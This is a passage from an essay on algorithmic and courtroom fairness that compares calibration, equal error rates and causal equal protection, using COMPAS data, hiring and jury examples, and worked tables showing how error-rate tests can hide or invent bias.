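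Fleisher's version works because all the coins in a run are the same, whereas people who give the same answers to a questionnaire can differ. To model them, suppose that a run labelled 60% really consists of 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Reading the label is still the best anyone can do without looking at the coins. But a two-tailed coin could never have landed heads, and the method makes a wrong prediction about the person holding it only because of the coins that other people hold. An innocent defendant is in a similar position, since they did not commit the crime, whatever people like them usually do.

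People in both rooms can make this legitimate complaint. It supports a demand for better evidence about individuals more directly than it supports equal error rates between groups. It becomes a complaint on behalf of a group when one group's runs are more mixed than the other's. For example, a lender may have long credit records for people born in the country and almost none for recent immigrants, so that careful and careless immigrant borrowers look alike. If the lender could easily collect better records, the immigrants would have the complaint that Lazar and Stone describe, that predictions about them are worse for no good reason.

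### Counting mistakes differently

David Gray Grant, a philosopher who defends equalized odds, thinks the usual definition counts the wrong things as mistakes. He discusses the American bank robber Willie Sutton, who wrote that he loved robbing banks and would start looking for the next job a week or two after the last. If a court released such a man and, by luck, he didn't commit another crime within two years, ProPublica would count a high-risk score for him as a false positive. But the score would have been right about him, because he was very likely to reoffend.

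Grant's revised criterion therefore depends on whether people had the relevant trait at the time of the decision, not on what happened later. Sometimes the trait is a disposition, such as being likely to reoffend. People who are alike in the trait must have the same chance of a correct decision, whatever their group.

The revision removes Hedden's counterexample. If the trait is having a coin that favours heads, the method classifies everybody correctly, and both error rates are zero in both rooms. A person whose coin favours heads but lands tails no longer counts as misclassified.

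Infra-marginality can still make Grant's error rates differ. Suppose that the labels are missing and a machine has to estimate each coin's chance of heads. Its estimate is 15 percentage points too low a quarter of the time, 15 points too high a quarter of the time, and otherwise right. In room A, these errors never move a coin across the threshold, because a 75% coin measured at 60% is still above it and a 12.5% coin measured at 27.5% is still below it. In room B, a quarter of the 60% coins are measured at 45% and a quarter of the 40% coins at 55%, which puts them on the wrong side of the threshold. Grant's error rates are therefore zero in room A and 25% in room B, although the machine treats all coins alike. Grant needs a further argument to explain why such a gap matters between races but not between rooms.

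He finds one in the evidence that disadvantage produces. Being poor or out of work tends to make people look as if they lack the traits that institutions reward, even when they have them. The COMPAS user manual describes some of the tool's questions as measuring a person's "level of legitimate economic opportunity". A law-abiding man who has never found steady work will resemble people who go on to reoffend and, unlike a law-abiding man with a degree and a good job, he may have nothing to show that he is different. Exceptions in disadvantaged groups therefore find it harder to prove that they are exceptions, and systems that judge by the available evidence will misjudge them more often.

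Grant's argument gives a reason to treat races differently from rooms. It would also explain Filbert's complaint if the good papers in his class were hard to recognise because of the students' background. But it supports equal error rates only where disadvantage makes people harder to judge, so it would not explain what was wrong with a system that made more mistakes about a privileged group.

The revision changes little for criminal verdicts. A defendant is already guilty or innocent before the trial, so a mistaken conviction counts as a mistake under both ways of counting. For the same reason, the coin example has no exact counterpart in a courtroom. A label that gave a defendant's true chance of being guilty would be either 0% or 100%, and a court that followed it would never make a mistake. Jurors have only evidence, which can be less clear in one group than in another.

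Grant's criterion still usually conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. It is also hard to apply, because officials can't observe the traits it refers to. Grant accepts that officials can't always tell whether their procedure is fair. That seems right for trials, where a court can follow all its rules and still convict an innocent person without knowing it.

### Does calibration fare better?

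Hedden's example does not refute calibration as a test of fairness, but that is only weak support for it. His argument for calibration is that anyone who interprets an uncalibrated score correctly must take race into account, which he thinks amounts to treating people differently because of their race.

Yet calibration can require officials to use a person's group. In a footnote, Hedden imagines people in two rooms with unlabeled coins. We know only that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance, so calibrated scores must depend on a person's room. If he had to choose, Hedden would be inclined to keep calibration and give up the rule against using group membership. Most people would find that choice much harder if the rooms were races and the prediction concerned guilt. The appeals court reversed the Vue brothers' convictions because jurors had heard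 testimony that encouraged this kind of reasoning.

Fleisher offers a case in which breaking calibration seems harmless. A city must decide which houses to clear of lead paint. Missing a dangerous house could poison a child, and the work is cheap, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a score of 10 corresponds to a higher chance of lead in their houses than in white homeowners' houses. The scores are not calibrated, but nobody has been treated unfairly. Someone could reply that giving every house the same score is a decision to treat them all rather than an estimate of risk. This is a good defence of calibration as a standard for estimates, but it implies that not every fair decision has to meet that standard.

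Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, attacks the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a score can be calibrated for some of these groups and not for others. In her example, everyone in the table has a risk score of 8:

| Group | Share who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| Black people | 80% |
| White people | 80% |
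| 35-year-olds | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Men | 92.5% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance of having the outcome is 80% if we think of her as white, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we consider her race, sex and age together. A judge cannot determine from calibration by race which figure to use. This is the reference class problem, which statisticians have struggled with since the nineteenth century. Hu adds that a judge with a general solution to it could work out Emily's chance directly and would not need an assurance that the scores were calibrated.

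Adding more groups does not fully solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group, for the same reason Kearns and colleagues gave about equal error rates. Hu thinks that examples such as Hedden's and Long's hide the difficulty because the people in them have only one feature, a room or a class. Hedden's example also differs from every real risk score because the label contains everything there is to know about a coin, so no further fact about its owner could change the prediction.

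Hu leaves open whether calibration might matter for some other reason. One possible reason is the effect Long described, in which judges take uncalibrated scores at face value and so detain black defendants at a lower average risk than white ones. Calibration by race prevents this, even if it does not settle what Emily's score means. Hu finds assurances about averages weak, because it is little comfort to an individual defendant that their group does as well on average as another. But error rates are group averages too, so this objection applies equally to calibration and classification parity.

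### A puzzle from hiring

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not expect calibration in ordinary life. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because past sexism kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee has a 90% chance of judging each applicant correctly, whether or not the applicant is qualified.

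| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants whom the committee approves | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants whom the committee approves | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Qualified share of those approved | 162 of 194 = 84% | 18 of 66 = 27% |

The error rates are 10% for both sexes, but the committee's approval is much better evidence for a man than for a woman. Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. Here the name would make no difference, so they would find no bias. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that there is none.

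He concludes that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

- Lack of calibration is not an unfair bias in hiring.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- Lack of calibration is an unfair bias in sentencing.

To defend his view of hiring, he supposes that the committee starts giving men five extra points for being men. This would narrow the gap in the last row of the table but not close it. Anyone who thinks that fairness requires calibration would then have to say that the men can still complain of bias, although the committee now favours them. He also finds no difference between hiring and sentencing that would justify different standards. An algorithm helps to make the decision in only one of the two, but he thinks that if a committee and a computer reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be incredible for only one of them to be unfair.

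Lippert-Rasmussen therefore uses Long's own argument to reject the claim about sentencing. If an unqualified man whom the committee turned down had been an unqualified woman, his chance of a mistaken approval would still have been 10%. He has no reason to wish he had been a woman, so by Long's reasoning he has no complaint about the lack of calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen's revised claim is that a lack of calibration is unfair in sentencing unless it merely reflects different base rates. He isn't certain that this is the right solution. A later version, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness.

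The example is less damaging to Hedden than it looks, because he defends calibration for scores and the committee gives only a yes or a no. In his rooms, the scores are calibrated, but a prediction of heads is right 75% of the time in one room and 60% in the other. The committee's approvals could also come from perfectly calibrated scores. If it approved everyone with at least a 25% chance of being qualified, it could approve men whose average chance was 84% and women whose average chance was 27% without misjudging either group. The example contradicts Hedden's criterion only if the committee gives the same score to men and women who have different chances.

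Discrimination can follow when approval is much stronger evidence of qualification in one group than in another. An employer who learned that 84% of the approved men but only 27% of the approved women were qualified would have a strong incentive to choose men from the list. Choosing men for that reason would be sex discrimination, even though the committee had not discriminated.

### Unequal rates as evidence

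If no statistical criterion is necessary for fairness, auditors of courts and risk scores still need to know how to use the numbers. Fleisher proposes that violating a criterion is evidence of unfairness, and satisfying it is evidence of fairness, but only where background knowledge makes it relevant. He adds that further information can defeat this evidence, and he applies the proposal to calibration as well as to equal error rates. Hedden similarly says that a violation may be prima facie evidence that a system uses group membership or a stand-in for it. Hellman takes nearly the same view of her ratio.

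A gap in error rates is weaker evidence of unfairness the more often a fair system would produce the same gap. Suppose an auditor thinks a risk score is as likely to be unfair as fair, and that 90% of unfair scores produce a large gap in false positive rates. If the groups have very different base rates, perhaps 80% of fair scores produce a large gap too, so finding one raises the probability of unfairness only from 50% to 53%. If the groups have similar base rates and similar proportions of unclear cases, perhaps only 10% of fair scores would produce such a gap, and finding one would raise the probability to 90%.

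The rooms in Hedden's thought experiment have equal base rates but very different proportions of unclear cases. He admits that this combination is unusual, because real groups with the same base rate probably have roughly similar distributions of risk. A large gap in error rates between real groups with equal base rates therefore deserves more suspicion than his example might suggest.

To treat the gap as evidence, an auditor also needs some independent idea of what it might be evidence of, such as a lower threshold for one race, worse data for one race, or a designer who did not bother to check. If the auditor rules all of these out, Hedden would say that the predictions are fair, although he might still want to do something about their effects. Loi and colleagues would still regard the unequal prospects themselves as unfair, and Grant's argument about evidence gives them a reason to think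 that races are different from rooms.

An auditor can look for unfair treatment in a risk score because the scores and thresholds are on record. Juries do not record how sure they were or why, so an auditor who found a racial gap in wrongful convictions could rarely rule out that jurors had required less proof against one race.

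## Can error rates be equal although the system is biased?

Equal rates of wrongful conviction across races do not rule out a lower standard of proof for one race. Di Bello and colleagues imagine a trial system in which jurors convict black defendants on less evidence than they require for white defendants. Prosecutors in this system also take black people to trial on weak evidence, but white people only on stronger evidence. The prosecutors' bias brings more black defendants to trial whom even biased jurors acquit, and these acquittals can make the error rates equal again.

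### Two biases that cancel

Di Bello and colleagues give no figures, but some are easy to supply. Suppose the evidence against each defendant is either borderline or weak. Borderline cases vary somewhat in strength and tend to be stronger against guilty people, so juries in these cases convict a larger share of the guilty than of the innocent. Borderline cases are exactly as strong against black defendants as against white defendants.

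| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent, borderline evidence | 10 of 100 convicted | 20 of 100 convicted |
| Innocent, weak evidence | nobody tried | 0 of 100 convicted |
| Guilty, borderline evidence | 50 of 100 convicted | 75 of 100 convicted |
| Guilty, weak evidence | nobody tried | 0 of 50 convicted |
| False positive rate | 10 of 100 = 10% | 20 of 200 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 50 of 100 = 50% | 75 of 150 = 50% |

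The court satisfies classification parity exactly, but an innocent black defendant facing borderline evidence is twice as likely to be convicted as a white one.

Correcting either bias alone would make the court fail the test. If prosecutors stopped bringing the weak cases, 100 innocent people would avoid a trial, and the only people worse off would be the victims of some guilty people, who would lose a small chance of a conviction. But the false positive rate for black defendants would rise to 20%, and their false negative rate would fall to 25%. If only the jury became fair, their false positive rate would be 5% and their false negative rate 67%, and the court would seem to favour black defendants.

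An observer who knew who was guilty might still notice that the false discovery rates differ, since 10 of the 60 white convicts are innocent (17%), compared with 20 of the 95 black ones (21%). Di Bello and colleagues show in a footnote that the false positive rates and the false discovery rates can both match. In their version more of the black defendants are innocent, so by Chouldechova's equation the false negative rates must differ, and the full criterion would detect the bias. But all three rates can match if the base rates do. Suppose the jury convicted all 100 of the guilty black defendants with borderline evidence, and prosecutors tried 100 guilty black people on weak evidence instead of 50. The false positive and false negative rates would still be 10% and 50%, and 20 of the 120 black convicts would be innocent (17%), the same share as among white convicts.

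Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation is enough to mislead. With 50 innocent black defendants facing weak evidence instead of 100, the false positive rates would be 13% and 10%, a small gap that hides a doubled risk. The two biases may also occur together, because a prosecutor who expects juries to convict black defendants more readily has a reason to bring weaker cases against them.

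The example shows that equal error rates are not enough for fairness. Loi and colleagues claim only that fairness requires equal prospects, so they can accept the example. They would have more trouble explaining what is unfair about this court, since before any evidence turns up, an innocent black defendant has the same 10% chance of conviction as an innocent white one. The average for innocent black defendants is that low only because it includes people whom the prosecutors should never have charged.

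### Adding innocent people to the pool

Biased prosecutors can lower a court's false positive rate by bringing more innocent people to trial. If the court convicts F of the N innocent people it tries, the rate is F/N. If it tries another M innocent people and acquits them all, the rate falls to F/(N + M), although no other verdict has changed.

Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from bail. Suppose prosecutors begin to enforce minor drug laws, mostly against black people. The people newly arrested are unlikely to commit violent crimes, so judges release them before trial. Judges detain as many harmless black defendants as before, but out of a larger total, so the false positive rate for black defendants falls. The bail system then appears to treat black people more fairly, although the new policy probably hurt them.

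The effect could be large enough to erase the gap in the COMPAS data. Of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 (44.8%) had higher-risk scores, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Police could have lowered the black rate to 23.5%, with no change to the scores, by arresting about 1,640 more black residents who would have received low scores and not reoffended.

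Error rates can also hide bias wherever officials choose whom to examine. Suppose officers stop 500 innocent white drivers and 1,000 innocent black drivers, and search 50 of each. They searched 10% of the innocent white drivers they stopped and 5% of the innocent black drivers, so they seem more lenient to black drivers, even though they stopped twice as many of them for no good reason. If the department ended the groundless stops, the search rate for innocent black drivers who are stopped would go up.

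A designer can also lower a group's false positive rate by predicting its members' behaviour badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated Broward County defendants' risk of violent reoffending and assumed that judges would detain everyone with a risk above 25%. They then deliberately threw away information about black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people into groups and giving everyone in a group its average score. About 21% of the black defendants had a new arrest for violence, so averaging pulled many black defendants' scores below 25%.

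The false positive rates became equal only when the scores for black defendants were barely better than guesses. At that point a random black reoffender outscored a random black non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from 76%. Which black defendants judges still detained depended more on chance than on risk. Averaged scores remain calibrated, so this system would pass tests of both calibration and equal false positive rates. Comparing false negative rates would probably reveal the bias, because judges would release many more of the black defendants who went on to commit violence.

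Hardt and colleagues hoped that requiring parity would push designers to collect better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel's experiment shows that a designer who needs only equal false positive rates can achieve them by using worse information instead.

### When the record is wrong

The examples so far assume that the auditor knows the truth about each person. In practice, an auditor of a risk score uses rearrest as a substitute for reoffending, so error rates that are equal when measured by rearrest can be unequal when measured by actual reoffending.

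Suppose a tool scores 1,000 black and 1,000 white defendants. In each group, the police rearrest 500 people. The tool had flagged 350 of them, and 100 of the 500 whom the police did not rearrest. The measured false positive rate is 20% for both races, and the measured false negative rate is 30%. Now suppose the arrest records are accurate for the black defendants, but 100 of the white defendants who were not rearrested had reoffended without getting caught. The tool had flagged 70 of those 100, the same share as among the white defendants who were rearrested.

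| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Measured false positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 100 of 500 = 20% |
| True false positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 30 of 400 = 7.5% |
| Measured false negative rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 150 of 500 = 30% |
| True false negative rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 180 of 600 = 30% |

Black defendants who committed no new crime were more than two and a half times as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label, but the audit found equal false positive rates. This happened because most of the white defendants it counted as false positives had committed a crime without being caught.

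Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, call such people hidden recidivists and work out how far they could shift each error rate. The shift depends on their scores. If the tool had flagged only 10 of the 100 hidden white recidivists, the true false positive rate for white defendants would be 22.5%, higher than the measured one. Hidden recidivists make the measured rate too high if the tool flags a larger share of them than of the people with no recorded reoffence. A reasonably accurate tool will usually do so, because people who reoffend without getting caught probably resemble those who do get caught.

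They applied the method to the COMPAS data, assuming that the police had caught every black reoffender but had missed enough white ones to make the two races' true reoffending rates equal. The gaps in error rates had usually been explained by the difference in base rates, but removing that difference widened the gaps under most assumptions about which white defendants were the hidden reoffenders. At the threshold ProPublica used, no amount of hidden white reoffending could have equalised both error rates.

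These calculations leave out false arrests, which distort the record in another way. If the police arrest an innocent man whom the tool had flagged, the mistaken prediction is recorded as correct. If this happens more often to black people, their measured false positive rate will be too low.

How badly arrests misrepresent offending depends on the crime. Police arrest black people for drug crimes out of proportion to their drug use, but the pattern differs for violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, and generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault.

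The main reason was that police forces that dealt with a larger share of black offenders made arrests in fewer cases. The paper suggests that these forces may put less effort into investigating minor violence against black victims, or that black residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data omit unreported crimes, so the true arrest rates must be lower than the measured ones.

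Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's claim that rearrest data exaggerate racial differences therefore fits drug crimes better than assaults, for which the data may understate the differences. If a tool's measured false positive rates are equal, its true rate is probably higher for black people when it predicts drug arrests, but may be higher for white people when it predicts assault arrests. A tool that predicts any new arrest combines both errors.

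Bail records are also incomplete, because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, treat the true outcomes as unobserved and use a statistical model to estimate them together with judges' error rates. They estimate the rate of wrongful detention at 39.7% for white defendants and 51.4% for black defendants. This is one of the few estimates made without assuming the official record is correct, but it relies on modeling assumptions that nobody can check against the true outcomes.

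Convictions are also a poor measure of guilt. The biased jury in the earlier example convicted 20 innocent black defendants. If a risk score had flagged those 20 people, anyone who treats convictions as proof of guilt would count all 20 flags as correct. Exonerations correct only some of these errors. Suppose juries wrongly convict 20 black and 10 white defendants, and lawyers later clear a quarter of the black defendants and half of the white ones. The record would then show five wrongful convictions in each group.

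### Checking every stage

A defender of classification parity can reply that the auditor's mistake was to test only the trial. The prosecutors also classify people when they decide whom to charge, and the auditor could test that decision or the whole process from suspicion to verdict.

Suppose the police refer 200 innocent suspects of each race to the prosecutors, and the evidence is borderline against half of each group and weak against the other half. Prosecutors charge all the black suspects but only the white suspects against whom the evidence is borderline. The last column of the table adds police bias. The police also refer 200 innocent black people against whom there is no real evidence, and the prosecutors drop these cases.

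| Innocent people | White | Black | Black, with groundless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred by police | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Charged by prosecutors | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Convicted by juries | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Charged, as a share of those referred | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Convicted, as a share of those charged | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Convicted, as a share of those referred | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Without the groundless referrals, the reply succeeds. The prosecutors fail the test, and the process as a whole gives innocent black suspects twice the risk of conviction, which matches the jury's bias. An auditor who tested each decision separately would still blame only the prosecutors, because the jury passes the test.

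With the groundless referrals, the prosecutors, the jury, and the process from referral to verdict all pass the test of equal false positive rates. If the police also referred 75 guilty black people without real evidence, every false negative rate would match too. The police, the prosecutors and the jury are all biased against black people, but only a test that starts before the referrals could detect it.

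The auditor could therefore start with all the innocent residents of each race, because the police can't add to their number. In this example twice as many innocent black residents go to prison, so the gap would show if the two populations are the same size. The comparison of exonerations per head, which put the risk for black Americans about seven times higher, works this way. But police neglect can hide a bias from this test. If the police investigated so few crimes in black neighbourhoods that only 100 innocent black residents came under suspicion, a 10% risk of conviction would produce 10 wrongful convictions, the same number as for white residents. Each innocent black suspect would still face twice the risk of an innocent white suspect. The lower arrest rates in places with more black offenders suggest that such neglect is a real possibility.

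Huq would look further, at an algorithm's long-term effects on racial inequality in society. Hellman replies that the relevant comparison is between the black and white people whom the algorithm scores. Her comparison is better for judging whether one decision is fair, but it takes the pool of people as given, so it is open to the kind of distortion the prosecutors caused. Huq's is harder to distort, but if it showed that the courts were increasing inequality, it would not show whether the police, the prosecutors or the jurors were responsible.

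Researchers can also study decisions without error rates, by comparing the outcomes of similar cases. *Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025) does this for juries. In an American trial, each side may remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, and a side that uses up all its removals has probably drawn an unfavourable group of people. Because the draw is random, defendants with an unlucky draw should otherwise resemble those without one. Black defendants with an unlucky draw were about 19 percentage points more likely to be convicted than other Black defendants.

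Kostyshak and Sukhatme did not need to know who was guilty. Prosecutors could not have produced this result by adding weak cases, because those would be spread evenly between lucky and unlucky draws of the jury pool. The finding shows that a black defendant's verdict depends heavily on who happens to be in the pool. It does not show that the average jury needs less evidence to convict black defendants than white ones. Testing that would require comparing black and white defendants in cases of equal strength.

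## Does the test work better if it asks about causes?

An innocent black defendant in the court with two biases could rightly complain that the jury would have been less likely to convict him if he had been white. Nobody in Hedden's coin example has a similar complaint, because a coin's label would be the same in either room. Di Bello and colleagues use this difference to explain what is wrong with classification parity. A person's group had no causal influence on the result in the examples where unequal error rates seemed fair, but it did in the biased court, where the error rates were equal. Classification parity depends only on whether errors are correlated with group, so it can't distinguish a group that affects verdicts from one that is merely correlated with something else that does.

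One proposed replacement for classification parity is causal equal protection. Under this principle, a person's race, sex, class or other socially salient group may affect their risk of being misclassified only through its effect on whether they are actually guilty.

### Arrows and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In Beigang's example, a system relies on age, and age is correlated with religion. The graph has an arrow from age to the system's decision but none from religion to age. The correlation may exist because migrants tend to be young and recent migrants mostly share a religion, but a young member of that religion would be the same age with a different faith.

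Di Bello and colleagues contrast this with a court that uses low income and childhood exposure to violence to support the other evidence of guilt. Discrimination in hiring lowers the incomes of minorities, and segregation and underinvestment expose more of their children to violence. This graph has arrows from minority status to income and to exposure to violence, and from both of these to the verdict, so a change in minority status would affect the verdict.

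The do-operator, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks the difference between observing a variable and setting it. A storm is more likely when a barometer reads low, but forcing the needle down doesn't make a storm more likely. So P(storm | needle low) is high, while P(storm | do[needle low]) is the usual chance of a storm. To calculate the second probability from a causal graph, one deletes every arrow that points into the variable that was set, because its normal causes no longer control it, and then follows the remaining arrows forward.

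With A for group, Y for guilt and C for conviction, let R(a, y) be the risk of conviction if one set defendants' group to a and their guilt to y:

R(a, y) = P(C=1 | do[A=a], do[Y=y])

Causal equal protection requires that R(1, 0) = R(0, 0). The left side is the chance of conviction if defendants were innocent and belonged to group 1, with everything that would follow from belonging to it. The right side is the corresponding chance for group 0. For guilty defendants, the requirement is R(1, 1) = R(0, 1). Unlike classification parity, which compares two different sets of people, this formula compares the same people in two imagined situations.

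In Beigang's northern county, the system wrongly flagged 43% of the religion's members who would not reoffend and 25% of everyone else who would not. If the two religious groups are the same size, half of the county's offenders are young. Giving them all one religion would change nobody's age, so the system would flag half of them whichever religion it was, and the two sides of the formula are equal at 50%. (This is higher than both observed rates because do[Y=0] counts everyone as a person who won't reoffend, including the many young people who did.)

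The court with two biases, by contrast, violates the new principle. It tried 300 innocent people, 200 of them on borderline evidence. Its jury would convict 40 if all 300 were black and 20 if all 300 were white.

This calculation keeps the same people on trial when their race changes. If the change also affected whom prosecutors charged, and we looked only at people who reached trial, the risk would be 10% for either race and the bias would again disappear from the result. The formula therefore needs a fixed set of defendants, or a graph that treats the decision to charge as a separate step.

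### Setting guilt instead of observing it

The formula sets innocence with do[Y=0] instead of selecting the people who are in fact innocent, and the two methods can give different answers. Suppose a court treats gambling debts as evidence of theft, and half of the men and half of the women on trial have such debts. Debts push more men than women into theft. Among defendants with debts, 80% of the men and 40% of the women are guilty. Among those without debts, 20% of the men and 10% of the women are guilty. An innocent defendant's risk of conviction is 11% with a debt and 1% without one.

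Only 20% of the innocent men have debts, because most men with debts are guilty. Among innocent women the share is 40%. The observed false positive rates are therefore 3% for men and 5% for women, although sex affects neither who gets into debt nor how the jury treats it. If all the defendants were innocent, half of each sex would have debts, and the risk of conviction would be 6% for both. The formula correctly finds no influence of sex on the verdict except through guilt.

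An innocent woman might still object that her group's false positive rate is higher. On the causal view, she has no complaint based on her sex, because an innocent man with the same debts would run the same risk of a false positive. Loi and colleagues think groups should have equal prospects, and anyone who agrees with them has reason to side with her.

Di Bello and colleagues changed their account as they developed it. In a 2023 conference abstract, *Classification Parity, Causal Equal Protection and Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi defined the principle as counterfactual fairness among people with the same true status. Counterfactual fairness, which the computer scientist Matt Kusner and co-authors proposed in 2017, requires a decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group. Di Bello and colleagues called a violation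 pro tanto unfair "irrespective of the nature of the group in question", and added that courts must weigh this unfairness against any loss of accuracy.

Di Bello and colleagues posted the first full version in February 2024. It began with the right to equal protection that Di Bello and O'Neil had defended, stated the causal principle in words, and tested it mainly on an algorithm that labels people dangerous. By the fourth version, from February 2025, the principle had become a causal reading of classification parity, expressed in the formula above, and the main examples were about evidence at trial. The later versions apply the principle only to socially salient groups, so carriers of the MAOA gene variant have no complaint under it, although they would have had one under the abstract.

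### Three routes from group to verdict

A defendant's group can influence the verdict directly, indirectly through some trait that the court uses as evidence, or through guilt itself.

| Route | Example | Does it violate the principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Jurors require less evidence to convict black defendants | Yes |
| Indirect | Discrimination lowers incomes, and jurors treat a low income as evidence of theft | Yes |
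| Through guilt | Discrimination lowers incomes, poverty leads some people to steal, and the thieves leave fingerprints | No |

The test doesn't count the last route, from poverty through guilt to conviction. Suppose 60% of the defendants in a poorer group are guilty and 40% in a richer one. In both groups, investigators find fingerprints from 80% of the guilty and mistakenly match the prints of 1% of the innocent. The court convicts everyone with a match, which is 48% of the poorer group and 33% of the richer one. But in either group, an innocent defendant has a 1% risk of conviction and a guilty one has an 80% risk. Setting Y cuts the arrow from poverty to guilt, so no difference between the groups remains.

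This court would fail counterfactual fairness, because a thief from the poorer group might not have stolen, or left fingerprints, if he had been born into the richer one. That may be a fair complaint against society, but it is a strange reason to acquit him. In *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness*, Beigang argues that in some realistic circumstances, any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness must violate both equalized odds and predictive parity, the requirement that positive predictions be equally reliable in every group. Causal equal protection avoids one source of this conflict because it does not require a court to correct for group differences in guilt.

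The choice of which routes to count is a moral one. A 2020 essay in Phenomenal World argues that causal methods make the distinction between direct and indirect effects of race look natural, so that researchers count direct effects as discrimination and treat indirect ones as legitimate. Di Bello and colleagues instead count most indirect effects as unfair. They do draw a line at guilt, though, and no causal graph could show that this is the right place for it. The case for drawing it there comes from the purpose of a trial, which is to respond to what the defendant did.

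In this framework, predictive evidence, such as a violent childhood, comes before guilt on the causal graph because it concerns things that make a crime more likely. Diagnostic evidence, such as a fingerprint, comes after guilt because the crime produced it. When a court uses a defendant's childhood as evidence, group membership can influence the verdict by a path that does not pass through guilt. When the court uses a fingerprint, that influence normally has to pass through the crime.

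Di Bello and colleagues do not conclude that courts should accept only diagnostic evidence. Predictive evidence often helps a jury understand what happened and why, and it violates the principle only when membership in a socially salient group affects it. Diagnostic evidence can violate the principle too. They consider witnesses who testify only against members of one group. The testimony concerns the crime, so it is diagnostic, but the defendant's group determines whether the jury hears it. If some of the witnesses are mistaken, innocent members of that group face a risk of wrongful conviction that other innocent people don't. If all of them are honest and accurate, the testimony doesn't put innocent people in either group at risk, but guilty members of the other group escape conviction more often, so the court violates the half of the principle that concerns the guilty.

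### Poverty and violent childhoods

The court that relies on income and exposure to violence clearly violates the principle. In the earlier example of groups A and B, evidence of a trait raised the risk more for innocent members of the group where the trait was more common. If segregation and discrimination made a violent childhood more common in group A, the formula gives the same kind of gap. Jurors may treat everyone with the same childhood alike, but members of group A would have been less likely to have such a childhood if they had belonged to group B.

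This is why Di Bello and colleagues hold age fixed in one example and let income vary in the other. If they compared only people with equal incomes, a court that used income would seem unbiased. Their rule is to describe people in as much detail as the decision-maker does, but to let anything that group membership affects vary with the group.

In their first version, they also argue that using low income as evidence of crime can be unfair even if the process that links race to income is not unjust. If members of one race tend to earn less because their culture leads them to avoid the "rat race", the court would still expose innocent members of that race to a higher risk because of their race. They differ here from writers who look for morally objectionable causal paths, and from Hellman, whose idea of compounding injustice applies only if there was an earlier injustice. But someone could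 reply that a group whose members have chosen lower incomes has less reason to complain than one that employers have shut out.

### Innocent people near the scene

A witness says she saw the defendant near a burgled house an hour before the burglary. This is predictive evidence, because it shows that he had an opportunity. Using it is unobjectionable if race, sex and class do not affect who is nearby. But Di Bello and colleagues note that segregation and redlining, the old practice of denying mortgages in black neighbourhoods, influence where people of different races live and spend time. If burglaries are concentrated in black neighbourhoods, innocent black people are near the scene more often than other innocent people.

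Suppose witnesses place 30% of innocent black defendants and 10% of innocent white defendants near the scene, and the court convicts 10% of the innocent defendants placed there and 1% of the rest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent defendants seen near the scene | 30% | 10% |
| Risk of conviction with one rule for everyone | (30% × 10%) + (70% × 1%) = 3.7% | (10% × 10%) + (90% × 1%) = 1.9% |
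| Risk if the court discounts sightings of black defendants | (30% × 4%) + (70% × 1%) = 1.9% | 1.9% |

Di Bello and colleagues would let the court hear the testimony but discount it for some groups until the overall risks are equal, and they accept that this may require using race explicitly. In the table, the court would have to give sightings of black defendants so little weight that it convicted only 4% of the innocent black people seen near the scene.

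The evidence justifies some discount. As with mistaken accusations by eyewitnesses, a sighting is weaker evidence against members of a group when witnesses often see innocent members of that group nearby. However, that discount may not equalize the risks.

The remedy also creates new complaints. An innocent white man seen near the scene now has a 10% risk of conviction, while an innocent black man seen there has a 4% risk. The white man can say that he would have been safer if he had been black, and the same kind of complaint was supposed to show what was wrong with the biased court. Di Bello and colleagues can answer only that they assess the risk in aggregate, over all the ways race affects the verdict, which makes the principle less individual than it first appears. The discount would also lead the court to acquit more guilty black defendants. If guilty people of both races were equally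 likely to be seen nearby, a guilty black person would be less likely to be convicted than a guilty white person.

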